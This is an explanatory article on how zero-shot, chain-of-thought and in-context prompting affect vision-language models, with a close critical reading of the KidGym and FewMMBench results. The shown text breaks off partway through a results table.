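# How zero-shot, chain-of-thought and in-context prompting affect vision-language models, and when built-in reasoning makes chain-of-thought prompts redundant

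## Three ways to prompt a vision-language model, and what built-in reasoning means

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. A user can give it a photograph, a chart or a medical scan together with a question, and the model replies in words. Papers also call these models multimodal large language models (MLLMs).

The wording of a request, or prompt, affects how often a model answers correctly. A user can ask for the answer outright (zero-shot prompting), tell the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), or put solved examples before the question (in-context prompting, also known as few-shot prompting). These methods change only the text and images the model works from, not the model itself. Many recent models reason without being told to, so an instruction to reason may add nothing.

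### From an image and a question to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer a mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at others. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. The probability of a whole reply with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is therefore a product:

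p(reply | image, prompt) = p(y₁ | image, prompt) × p(y₂ | image, prompt, y₁) × p(y₃ | image, prompt, y₁, y₂) × …

An image must be turned into the same kind of vectors before it can join the sequence. In the usual design, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), an image encoder turns the picture into feature vectors, and a small connecting network translates these into the language model's vector space. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, the connecting network compresses each block of 2 × 2 features into one visual token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Google's Gemma 3 turns every image into 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026). A vision-language model then processes the image and the question as one sequence. In the older Qwen2.5-VL,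 for example, the image vectors go into the context like the embedding of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

In Gemma 3, the visual tokens can attend to one another but, as Gu and colleagues point out, not to a question that comes after them. The vectors for the image are therefore the same whatever the user asks. All the work specific to the question happens at later positions, in the tokens of the question and in any text the model generates before its answer. A direct answer leaves little room for this work. Writing out its reasoning first gives the model many more passes, each with access to the image and all its earlier steps.

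### One question in four forms

Suppose a photograph shows a table with five blue cups and three red ones, and a user wants to know how many more blue cups than red ones there are. The examples in the last two rows use a second photograph that shows a shelf with four green cups and one white one.

| Form | Prompt | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (zero-shot) | *Photo of the table.* How many more blue cups than red cups are there? Give only the number. | 2 |
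| Chain-of-thought | *Photo of the table.* How many more blue cups than red cups are there? Reason step by step, then give the number. | There are 5 blue cups and 3 red cups. 5 − 3 = 2. The answer is 2. |
| In-context | *Photo of the shelf.* How many more green cups than white cups are there? 3. *Photo of the table.* How many more blue cups than red cups are there? | 2 |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | *Photo of the shelf.* How many more green cups than white cups are there? There are 4 green cups and 1 white cup. 4 − 1 = 3. The answer is 3. *Photo of the table.* How many more blue cups than red cups are there? | There are 5 blue cups and 3 red cups. 5 − 3 = 2. The answer is 2. |

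In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) express the difference between the first two rows as two formulas. A direct answer is a = M(I, p, q), where M is the model, I is the images, p is an instruction such as "Please generate the answer directly," and q is the question. With a chain-of-thought instruction, the formula becomes r, a = M(I, p, q), where r is the reasoning that precedes the answer. The reasoning must come first because the model can use only what is already in the sequence when it generates the answer.

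A chain-of-thought prompt with no examples is also literally "zero-shot", and many authors call it that. Here, zero-shot prompting means asking for the answer alone, unless otherwise noted.

### Where the methods came from

All three ways of prompting began with text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with no examples, with one, and with as many as its context would hold, typically 10 to 100. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2%. They used "in-context learning" more broadly than most later authors, for instructions as well as examples. They also noted that the zero-shot setting can be "unfairly hard", since an instruction may leave the expected format unclear. An example can therefore raise a score just by showing that format.

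Chain-of-thought prompting began as a form of few-shot prompting. For *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight examples by hand, each with a question, a few sentences of working and an answer. Prompting with examples like these more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On problems that take a single step, the change was tiny or negative. Small models wrote fluent but illogical working and did not benefit. In one control experiment, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the working, and accuracy was about the same as with no working, so extra tokens alone were not enough. In another, working written after the answer did not help either.

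A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". They tested all four forms of prompt on one GPT-3 model. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model got 17.7% right when answering directly, 33.8% with eight plain examples, 78.7% with the added sentence alone and 93.0% with eight worked examples. For this model and this kind of problem, asking for written reasoning raised accuracy far more than adding plain examples did.

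The first few-shot vision-language models came from DeepMind, and their examples contained answers without reasoning. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) built a system called Frozen. They kept a language model's weights fixed and trained only an image encoder, which turned each picture into two vectors that the language model took as input alongside the words. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, Frozen scored 29.5% with no examples, 35.7% with one and 38.2% with four. A blind version, trained and tested with blacked-out images, scored 26.2%, 33.5% and 33.3%. Most of the benefit of the examples therefore remained when the system couldn't see the picture, and probably came from the form and range of the answers.

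Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, applied the idea to a much larger model, with up to 32 examples. Flamingo uses extra layers to let the text draw on image vectors, instead of placing those vectors among the words. Its VQAv2 score rose from 56.3% to 63.1% with four examples and 67.6% with 32. With 32 examples, it gained 18.2 points on VizWiz, another question-answering benchmark, but only 2.9 on TextVQA, where the questions are about writing in the image. The "zero-shot" prompt included two text examples without their images, so none of these gains is measured against a question with no examples.

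### What "already reasons internally" can mean

People who say that a model already reasons, and so needs no chain-of-thought prompt, may mean any of three things. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning explicit when the model writes the intermediate steps as text and implicit when they stay in its internal states. Explicit reasoning without a prompt has two different sources, training and habit.

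**Trained reasoning text.** Developers train reasoning models to produce a long reasoning text before each answer, and many products hide that text from the user. The Qwen Team released Qwen3-VL in "thinking" and "non-thinking" variants. The team lists three phases of later training: fine-tuning on long reasoning texts, imitation of stronger models, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. A thinking model already reasons step by step without being told to. If an instruction to do so is redundant, accuracy will be the same with and without it, but switching off the reasoning itself could still lower accuracy a great deal.

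**Spontaneous reasoning.** A model with no built-in reasoning mode, or with the mode switched off, may still write out its working when the user wants only an answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, put text-only questions to 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download. When told to show no working, the models still gave long answers about a third of the time, and many of those answers contained reasoning. A chain-of-thought prompt is therefore only partly redundant for such models. It changes little on questions where the model would have reasoned anyway, and may still help on the rest. Spontaneous reasoning also makes the prompt's effect harder to measure, so Ariel and colleagues compared direct answers they only requested with answers they forced by starting the model's reply and cutting it off after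 a few words.

**Computation without text.** The network can also work something out across its layers before it produces any tokens. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) traced this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was asked to count black dots and reply with only the number. The researchers stored the model's internal vectors for an image with, say, five dots. They then ran the model on a matching image with three dots and swapped in some of the stored vectors at one layer. If the answer changed from three to five, those vectors carried the count. Before layer 15, the count was mainly in the visual tokens. Over the next several layers it moved to the last token of the prompt, and by layers 27 and 28 the correct number was the most probable next token.

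If this internal computation is good enough, both the written steps and the instruction to produce them are redundant, because the steps add length and cost without improving accuracy. But counting dots is a simple task that may not qualify as reasoning, and the model got only 76% of the images right, even though none had more than ten dots. Evidence that a model computes internally does not show that written steps are redundant. Testing that requires comparing the model's accuracy with and without them.

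The boundary between text and silent computation is somewhat blurred. *LanteRn* (2026) presents a model that mixes words with compact visual vectors as it works towards an answer. The vectors add steps that people can't read as text.

### Gain, and why it shrinks

The usual measure of what a prompting method contributes is its gain:

gain = accuracy with the method − accuracy with the baseline

The result is in percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 80% is a gain of 30 points. The baseline for chain-of-thought prompting is normally the direct answer. Few-shot chain-of-thought has several possible baselines, and the gain depends on which one is used. On MultiArith, Kojima and colleagues measured 93.0% with few-shot chain-of-thought, a gain of 75.3 points over the direct answer, 59.2 over plain examples and 14.3 over the step-by-step sentence alone.

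Gain is the score with a method minus the baseline score, so it falls when the baseline improves, even if the score with the method stays the same. The models below are invented, and all are scored on the same test.

| Invented model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons only when told to | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| Writes reasoning unasked on 60% of questions | 68% | 80% | 12 |
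| Works out more inside the network | 76% | 80% | 4 |
| Writes reasoning before every answer, by training | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Cannot use written reasoning on this test | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The 68% in the second row averages 50% accuracy on the four in ten questions that the model answers directly and 80% on the six in ten where it reasons first, assuming that the two groups are equally hard. Reasoning raises this model's accuracy by 30 points, as it does for the model in the row above, but the comparison shows a gain of only 12 points. The last two rows both show zero gain, one because the model already had the benefit of reasoning in the baseline and the other because the model could not benefit from it. A small gain is therefore weak evidence that a chain-of-thought prompt is redundant, unless the study also reports the accuracies behind the gain and what the model wrote in the baseline.

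The phrase used to prompt for the final answer can also change the baseline score. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues got 12.7% from direct answers with one phrase and 54.3% with a second. Guessing would score about 50%, so many replies to the first phrase were presumably not in a form the scoring could use. Chain-of-thought accuracy changed little, from 54.8% with the first phrase to 52.3% with the second, so its gain over direct answers was 42.1 points with the first and −2.0 with the second.

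Evidence on vision-language models needs to show which tasks benefit from each prompting method, and how those benefits depend on the model's size, its training, and how much it reasons when the prompt asks only for an answer. The most direct way to find out which tasks benefit is to run all the methods on the same tasks, as the interactive benchmark KidGym does.

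## KidGym: one test of all three methods on interactive tasks

Researchers at ShanghaiTech University built KidGym, a set of twelve small games for testing vision-language models. A model sees a picture of a scene on a grid and chooses an action from a list. It then sees the changed scene and chooses again, until the game ends. In *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on all twelve games with a direct prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and an in-context prompt.

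The KidGym paper concludes that chain-of-thought prompts help ordinary models but make no substantial difference to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. It also concludes that examples can lower scores on tasks that need memory or learning, because models focus too much on the example and too little on the current scene. The results show gains from chain-of-thought for every kind of model, but they don't establish whether o3 can benefit from the prompt or why examples lower scores.

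### The twelve games

The games are loosely modeled on the Wechsler scales, a family of intelligence tests for children. Each game mainly tests one or two of five abilities.

| Game | What the model must do | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Put each item in the basket of the stated color | Execution |
| Selection | Remember items from the first image, then pick them out | Memory |
| Sorting | Rank animals by a rule that may be false, such as "lighter animals are slower" | Learning |
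| Maze | Collect keys, open doors of the same color and reach a diamond | Planning |
| Filling | Choose the missing pieces of an animal picture | Perception reasoning |
| Puzzle | Choose the missing pieces of an abstract pattern | Perception reasoning |
| Placement | Put an item on the side opposite to the one named | Learning, perception reasoning |
| Counting | Collect an exact number of items from piles of one to three | Perception reasoning, planning |
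| Decode Maze | Solve a maze in which a chart pairs keys with doors of other colors | Learning, planning |
| Memory Maze | Solve a maze and open the chest that stands where the diamond was | Memory, planning |
| Memory Filling | Complete an animal picture after the target has disappeared | Memory, perception reasoning |
| Memory Decode | Remember which items form pairs, then pick the partner of a given item | Memory, learning |

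"Execution" means carrying out simple instructions correctly. "Learning" means applying a new rule from the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. "Memory" means finding the right earlier image in the prompt and using it. In a memory game, information the model needs disappears from the scene after the first step, but the model can still see it because Ye and colleagues include all the earlier images in each later prompt. In the other games, the model receives only the current image.

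Each of the twelve games has three levels. Selection, for example, has one, two or three items to remember, and Maze has one, two or three doors. The researchers ran 100 episodes at each level of each game, or 3,600 per model for each kind of prompt. The software places the items at random and varies the setting among farms, canteens, supermarkets and other scenes, so a model is unlikely to have seen the same episode in training.

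The actions are high-level, such as "pick up the basketball", so a model doesn't have to steer a character across the grid. A "backpack" at the bottom of the picture shows what it is carrying. An episode counts as a success only if the model follows an optimal solution, so one wrong or wasted action is presumably enough to fail. University students who took the same test online succeeded at least 92% of the time in every cell of the results. Random choices succeed about 14% of the time on average, but the rate varies a lot, for example from 25% at the first level of Selection to 2% at the third.

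### The three prompts

All the prompts begin with the same rules, which explain the numbered items and the lettered backpack slots. They end with the goal and a list of possible actions in random order, each labeled with a letter.

- **Direct:** the model must give only the letter of its chosen action.
- **Chain-of-thought:** the model must first think the problem through and then give the letter, with the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections.
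- **In-context:** before the goal, the prompt contains one solved episode of the same game, with an image of every step, the correct action and the reason for it.

The in-context prompt's example contains written reasoning, as in few-shot chain-of-thought, but Ye and colleagues asked the model to write out its own reasoning only in the chain-of-thought runs. In the in-context runs, the model therefore seems to have been given a worked example and replied with a letter. No KidGym run combines a worked example with written reasoning from the model, the combination that scored highest on arithmetic in Kojima and colleagues' experiments.

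The scoring method could also affect the comparison. The software first looks for the marked answer section. If there isn't one, it searches the whole reply for the wording of any listed action and accepts the first match. A model that left out the markers and discussed an action before rejecting it could therefore get the wrong score. This is more likely with long replies than with single-letter replies, so it could make chain-of-thought look slightly worse than it is. The paper does not report how often the software used this search.

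### One Selection episode under each prompt

In one first-level episode of Selection, the first image shows a toy car in the left margin, and the only action is "continue". In the second image, the margin is empty and the scene contains four toys, labeled 0 to 3. The model must choose the car. Suppose the car has label 0 and choosing it is option C.

With the direct prompt, a successful model replies "A" to continue and then "C". It has to compare the toys in the second image with the one in the first without writing out any reasoning.

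With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model can write at the first step that the item to remember is a toy car. At the second step, it can describe the four toys, match one to the car and answer "C". The published evaluation procedure carries the conversation history from one step to the next. If that history includes the model's earlier replies, it can read "toy car" at the second step and has less need to look back at the image. Chain-of-thought would then turn a visual memory task partly into a reading task.

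The in-context prompt starts with a solved episode about sushi. The sushi appears in the margin, with an explanation that the model should remember it and choose "continue". Next comes an explanation that the food labeled 0 is sushi, so the right action is to choose label 0. The model then gets the toy-car episode and must again answer with only a letter.

One risk is that a model copies label 0 from the example, though in this invented case label 0 is also the right answer. The wording of the goal is also ambiguous. The model must remember the item "in the first image", but the prompt now begins with the example's images, so the first image is literally the one with the sushi. The goals of the other three memory games contain the same phrase. A model that looked at the wrong image would fail because of this ambiguity, even if it had no tendency to copy from examples.

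### Average scores

Ye and colleagues report a success rate for each cell but no overall average for each prompt. The averages below weight all 36 cells equally. The gains are percentage-point increases over the direct prompt, calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | In-context | Gain from chain-of-thought | Gain from example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63% | 68% | 68% | +5.4 | +4.6 |
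| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 51% | 31% | +5.2 | −14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 47% | 41% | +4.0 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 45% | 25% | +12.0 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 32% | 40% | 21% | +8.2 | −11.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 27% | 40% | 15% | +12.9 | −11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14% | 20% | 11% | +6.3 | −3.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 14% | 17% | 13% | +3.7 | −0.6 |

The ninth model, DeepSeek-VL2, scored close to chance with all three prompts.

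Chain-of-thought raised the average score of every model in the table, and the example lowered the average of every model except o3. The two smallest models already scored about as well as random choice with the direct prompt. Their scores had little room to fall, so their small losses don't show that they handle examples well. With an example, InternVL3-78B fell almost to the level of random choice.

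Chance could account for some of the differences between prompts. The standard error of a success rate p over n episodes is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 episodes and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so two prompts need to differ by roughly 14 points in a single cell for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The threshold is about 8 points for a game's average over three levels and a little over 2 for the average over all 36 cells. Most of the gains and losses in the table are therefore too large to be sampling error, but many differences on individual games are small enough that they could be.

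With chain-of-thought, o3 gained 5.4 points on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.0, although Ye and colleagues use the two models as an example of the opposite pattern, calling Gemini's improvement "remarkable" and contrasting it with the lack of change in o3. Nearly half of Gemini's gain came from Decode Maze. On the first level of that game, its score rose from 10% with direct prompting to 61% with chain-of-thought. Random choices would be expected to score 25%, so some of that rise may be recovery from an unusually bad baseline.

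### Which games benefit from written reasoning

The next table gives the results for each game. The "five models" are the larger ones other than o3: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B. "CoT" is the gain from chain-of-thought and "Example" is the gain from the in-context prompt, both in points over the direct score.

| Game | Five models: direct | CoT | Example | o3: direct | CoT | Example |
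|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 47% | +23 | −12 | 97% | 0 | +2 |
| Sorting | 41% | +18 | −5 | 96% | −2 | −15 |
| Maze | 23% | +17 | −6 | 52% | +27 | +30 |
| Selection | 72% | +12 | −29 | 100% | 0 | −2 |
| Placement | 52% | +10 | −8 | 90% | +3 | +5 |
| Memory Maze | 2% | +7 | +1 | 22% | +34 | +39 |
| Decode Maze | 20% | +5 | −8 | 51% | +3 | +6 |
| Counting | 11% | +4 | −10 | 23% | −2 | +1 |
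| Memory Decode | 95% | +2 | −18 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Filling | 32% | +2 | −11 | 55% | +3 | −4 |
| Memory Filling | 27% | +2 | −10 | 56% | 0 | −4 |
| Puzzle | 12% | 0 | −1 | 14% | −1 | −3 |

Ye and colleagues identify Classification, Placement and Sorting as games that benefit from chain-of-thought. They suggest that writing out its reasoning makes a model consider the purpose of each action, which reduces errors. Averaged across the five models, results improved with chain-of-thought in all three games, and also in Maze and Selection.

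The results varied widely between models. On Classification, GPT-4o rose from 28% to 72%, while Claude had little room to improve and went from 90% to 91%. Gemini fell from 68% to 63%, a change small enough to be chance.

The size of the gain on Classification may have a simple explanation. At the first level, a model has to pick up two items and put each in the right basket, which takes four actions. If it gets each action right with probability s, and errors are independent, it completes an episode of n actions with probability:

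success = sⁿ

GPT-4o's success rate at this level rose from 46% to 95%, which in this rough model corresponds to accuracy per action rising from about 82% to 99%. A moderate improvement in each action can produce a much larger one over a whole episode. A benchmark with one question per image would show only the smaller gain, so gains on KidGym are not directly comparable with gains on ordinary visual questions.

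Written reasoning barely helped on Filling, Memory Filling and Puzzle. In these games the model has to see how a piece fits into a picture, and the shapes in Puzzle are hard to describe in words. All the models scored close to chance on Puzzle with all three prompts. If a model can't tell the pieces apart, writing more about them is unlikely to help.

At the first level of Counting, larger images helped Claude and o3 more than chain-of-thought prompts did. When Ye and colleagues enlarged each grid cell from 64 to 96 pixels across, Claude's success rate rose from 54% to 79% and o3's from 30% to 59%. With the original images, chain-of-thought raised Claude's rate only to 59% and lowered o3's to 25%. These two models seem to have failed mainly because they couldn't separate the items in a pile. GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL scored zero at every resolution.

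### Does o3 already have the benefit of chain-of-thought?

Because o3 is a reasoning model, its "direct" score can already include hidden reasoning. Ye and colleagues use this to explain the similar results with and without the chain-of-thought prompt.

The results fit the paper's conclusion when Maze and Memory Maze are left out. The overall averages seem to contradict it because o3 gained more than Claude or Gemini, but those two games account for nearly all of o3's gain. Over the other ten games, o3 gained just 0.4 points, well within sampling error, while the five other large models gained between 3.8 and 13.3 points each.

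These results still aren't strong evidence that the chain-of-thought prompt is redundant for o3. On Classification, Sorting and Selection, where the other models gained a lot, o3 scored at least 96% with the direct prompt and could hardly improve. On Filling, Memory Filling, Puzzle and Counting, o3 had plenty of room to improve, but the other models gained little there either. Chain-of-thought prompting may not help with those games, whether or not a model already reasons.

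Maze is the best game for testing whether the chain-of-thought prompt is redundant for o3, because ordinary models benefit from the prompt there and o3 is far from perfect. With the prompt, o3's score rose from 52% to 79%. Taken at face value, this suggests that an explicit instruction to reason can help even a reasoning model, perhaps by leading it to plan for longer. The paper doesn't settle this, since it doesn't report how much hidden reasoning o3 did with each prompt.

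But the maze results are odd. These are o3's success rates at each level:

| Game and prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, direct | 87% | 42% | 27% |
| Maze, chain-of-thought | 95% | 70% | 73% |
| Maze, in-context | 89% | 77% | 79% |
| Memory Maze, direct | 44% | 18% | 5% |
| Memory Maze, chain-of-thought | 47% | 50% | 71% |
| Memory Maze, in-context | 66% | 63% | 54% |

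With the direct prompt, o3 did worst on the hardest level of Memory Maze, which has three doors instead of one or two. With chain-of-thought, it did best on that level, scoring 21 points higher than on the second level, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern with chain-of-thought, scoring 16%, 1% and 34% on the three levels, although it scored zero on all three with the direct prompt.

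One possible cause is that the mazes, the step limit or the scoring changed between the direct runs and the later ones. That would explain why chain-of-thought and the worked example, two quite different prompts, raised o3's scores by similar amounts. Gemini's results are some evidence against this, because its average on Maze was the same with chain-of-thought as with the direct prompt, and an easier game should have helped Gemini too. Ye and colleagues do not comment on the pattern. Until someone explains it, the results on the two mazes are poor evidence for or against redundancy.

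The conclusion about built-in reasoning is also based on o3 alone. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did about as well as o3 with the direct prompt, were not tested with chain-of-thought or in-context prompts.

It is also unclear whether Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet represent models without built-in reasoning. Both can run with a reasoning mode on or off, and the paper gives no setting for either. Their small gains, 4.0 and 5.2 points, would be further evidence that a prompt adds little to built-in reasoning if the mode was on, but evidence that some ordinary models also gain little if it was off. Experiments that switch reasoning on and off within one model avoid this ambiguity.

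### Do examples harm memory and learning?

Ye and colleagues write that examples can hurt performance in Selection, a memory game, and Sorting, a learning game. They say the model sometimes repeats a pattern from the example and overlooks what is different about the current scene.

For memory, the average results partly agree. The example lowered the five models' scores on Selection by an average of 29 points, more than on any other game. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 82% to 23%, Claude from 72% to 42% and GPT-4o from 75% to 50%. Memory Decode had the next largest average fall.

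But the example affected much more than Claude's use of earlier images. Claude's scores fell on nine of the twelve games, and the two largest falls were on Classification (from 90% to 53%) and Counting (from 38% to 4%), neither of which is a memory game. Its average score fell 12 points on the four games that involve memory and 16 points on the other eight.

There are also exceptions in the other direction. Gemini's score on Selection rose from 77% to 80% with the example, which is within sampling error but certainly isn't a large loss. On the same game, o3 fell from 100% to 98%. Its biggest gain from the example came on Memory Maze, but the strange maze results make that hard to interpret.

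The evidence on learning is weaker still. The five models lost only 5 points on average on Sorting. Claude fell from 64% to 46%, but Gemini rose from 43% to 47% and InternVL3-78B from 32% to 36%. o3 shows the clearest harm to learning, falling from 96% to 82%. With 300 episodes per prompt, a fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The Sorting example may explain the fall. Its rule is that lighter animals are slower, so the solution ranks a mouse as slower than an elephant. In other episodes, lighter animals can be faster, and a model that applied the example's rule there would get the order wrong. This fits the idea of over-reliance on examples, but the paper does not report whether o3's errors occurred mainly in episodes with the opposite rule.

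Some models may also have copied the example in Counting. In that example, the goal is to collect one egg, and the solution is to pick it up and then declare the task complete. At the third level, a model must collect between three and nine items, usually from several piles, so a model that imitated the example would stop too early. Claude and Gemini did very badly on Counting after seeing the example, though o3 did not. A list of the actions that the models chose could confirm or rule out copying.

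### Flaws in the examples and the published results

Flaws in the examples may have caused some of the harm. The Decode Maze example contradicts itself. Its first step is to pick up the yellow key (item 2), because a yellow key opens the red door. The next step is to pick up a blue key (item 1), because a red door blocks the path. The example then labels item 1 as the diamond and has the model take it. It never uses a key to open the door. The second step also begins with a remark about remembering the diamond's position, which belongs to Memory Maze.

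A model that followed this example would learn the wrong rules. GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B all did worse on Decode Maze with the example than without it, while o3 and Gemini did better. The Puzzle example has a smaller mistake. It describes the missing part as a triangle but then matches a piece to "the missing feet", a phrase that makes sense only for the pig in the Filling example.

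These flaws, the ambiguous "first image" or the extra length of the prompt could explain some of the same results as over-reliance. For instance, a model that confuses the example's images with those in the current episode will do badly on memory games, just as it would if it copied the example's answer. A weaker model might also lose track of a long series of images without copying anything, which would be consistent with InternVL3-78B's fall almost to the level of random choice.

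Researchers would need to change one feature of the example at a time to separate the explanations. They could correct the errors, remove the written reasons, swap the item in the example or replace "the first image" with an unambiguous phrase. They could also count how often a model's wrong answer matched the example. Ye and colleagues did none of this, so their experiment shows that these examples lowered most models' scores but doesn't show that over-reliance was the cause. Other researchers have tested directly for copying by altering the examples.

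At least one set of published scores also appears to be wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has identical scores with chain-of-thought and with the example at all three levels of two games: 19%, 2% and 0% on Memory Maze, and 97%, 98% and 97% on Memory Decode. Six exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, particularly since the model's scores on most other games fell sharply with the example. Someone probably copied the numbers from one table to the other, and it isn't clear which prompt they belong to.

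The broad result holds despite the mistake, since the example still lowered the model's average from 29% to 14% when those two games are excluded. The mistake does affect the estimate for Memory Decode. Leaving this model out raises the average loss from 18 points to 24 for the remaining four, which somewhat strengthens the case that the example harms memory.

An independent rerun could settle several of these questions. The code has been public since September 2025, but no one seems to have published a replication of the prompt comparison. The project page, ShanghaiTech University AIDA Lab's *KidGym* (2025), presents only the zero-shot results.

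## Multiple-choice benchmarks that add examples and written reasoning

Ye and colleagues gave each model one worked example and had it reply with a letter, so they didn't test what happens when a model sees several examples and then writes out its own reasoning. Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *FEWMMBENCH* on 26 open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used zero, four or eight examples, chosen at random or by similarity to the question, and added written reasoning to some of the similar ones.

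Examples made little difference on average to models that already followed instructions, but greatly improved those that did not. Written reasoning lowered the average score of almost every model, the opposite of the KidGym result.

### How FewMMBench works

FewMMBench has 3,250 test questions, all from existing benchmarks. Some are ordinary multiple-choice questions. In others, the model must choose which of two captions correctly describes a picture.

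| Task | What the model must do | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute recognition | Match colors, shapes and materials to objects | Both |
| Object recognition | Identify objects or say whether they are present | Both |
| Plurality | Tell one object from several | Captions |
| Counting | Give the number of objects | Both |
| Spatial relations | Say where objects are in relation to each other | Both |
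| Action recognition | Identify an action and who performs it | Captions |
| Commonsense reasoning | Combine the picture with everyday knowledge | Multiple choice |
| Temporal reasoning | Follow events across several frames, joined into one image | Multiple choice |
| Coreference | Work out what a pronoun refers to | Captions |

The researchers used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to turn each question and its image into a vector. From a large pool V, they then selected a set X of 250 test questions for each task and format by looking for a high value of:

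f(X) = Σ sᵢⱼ (i outside X, j in X) − λ Σ sᵢⱼ (i and j both in X)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between questions i and j. The first sum is large when the selected questions resemble many of those left out, which means they represent the pool well. The second sum penalizes selecting questions that resemble each other, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Each test question's examples were the eight most similar questions left in the pool. This step does not penalize redundancy, so the examples may closely resemble one another.

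The source benchmarks contain no written reasoning, so Dogan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, one of the tested models, produce an answer and an explanation for each example. If the answer was wrong or the explanation incomplete, they gave the model the correct answer and had it write a new explanation. An automatic filter then removed poor results. Explanations written after the model was given the answer may justify that answer without showing how to reach it from the picture.

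### Examples mostly showed base models how to answer

A base model has learned to continue material like that in its training data. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on requests paired with suitable replies. FewMMBench includes both versions of three models. The table gives their average accuracy over the nine tasks, with four randomly chosen examples.

| Model | Version | No examples | Four examples | Gain |
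|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Base | 18.4% | 62.2% | +43.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Instruction-tuned | 65.5% | 68.3% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Base | 36.2% | 79.1% | +42.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Instruction-tuned | 76.0% | 80.2% | +4.2 |
| xGen-MM | Base | 15.8% | 38.4% | +22.6 |
| xGen-MM | Instruction-tuned | 70.0% | 68.8% | −1.2 |

Most of the base models' gains probably came from learning the answer format. Without examples, the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B scored 9.2% on coreference, where guessing between the two captions would score 50%. The scoring software could read at most about 18% of the model's replies, assuming those it could read were at least as accurate as guesses. With four random examples, the model scored 90.8%. Four examples are much more likely to have shown the model what an answer should look like than to have taught it to resolve pronouns.

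Four random examples raised the scores of the 23 instruction-tuned models by an average of just 0.4 points. Dogan and colleagues conclude that these models gain little because they already know how to approach the tasks. But eleven of the models improved, eleven got worse and one stayed the same, with changes ranging from +7.3 points for InternVL3-8B-Instruct to −6.7 for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, which had been trained on prompts with several images. On a test of this size, a difference of more than about two points between two averages is unlikely to be chance, so examples help some of these models and harm others. A model's existing skill can't explain the losses.

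Similar examples were no better than random ones overall. Compared with four random examples, four similar ones raised a model's average by at most 1.4 points, and they lowered Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct's by 3.5 points. The difference could be larger on individual tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct scored 69.2% on commonsense reasoning with random examples and 77.6% with similar ones.

Increasing the number of similar examples from four to eight changed no model's average by more than 2.4 points. Dogan and colleagues suggest that extra examples can distract a model from the question, or that a strong model stops benefiting after the first few. They didn't vary the order of the examples or test other wordings of the prompt.

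### Written reasoning lowers most scores

The next table compares two models with no examples, with eight similar examples, and with the same examples plus reasoning.

| Task | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct: none | Examples | With reasoning | Qwen2-VL-7B base: none | Examples | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 85.8% | 86.8% | 81.6% | 50.0% | 78.4% | 73.4% |
| Objects | 87.8% | 88.8% | 88.2% | 62.6% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
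| Plurality | 86.8% | 91.2% | 90.4% | 15.6% | 87.2% | 85.6% |
| Counting | 74.0% | 77.2% | 72.0% | 59.2% | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Spatial relations | 75.8% | 78.2% | 76.6% | 39.4% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Actions | 90.0% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 10.4% | 91.6% | 91.2% |
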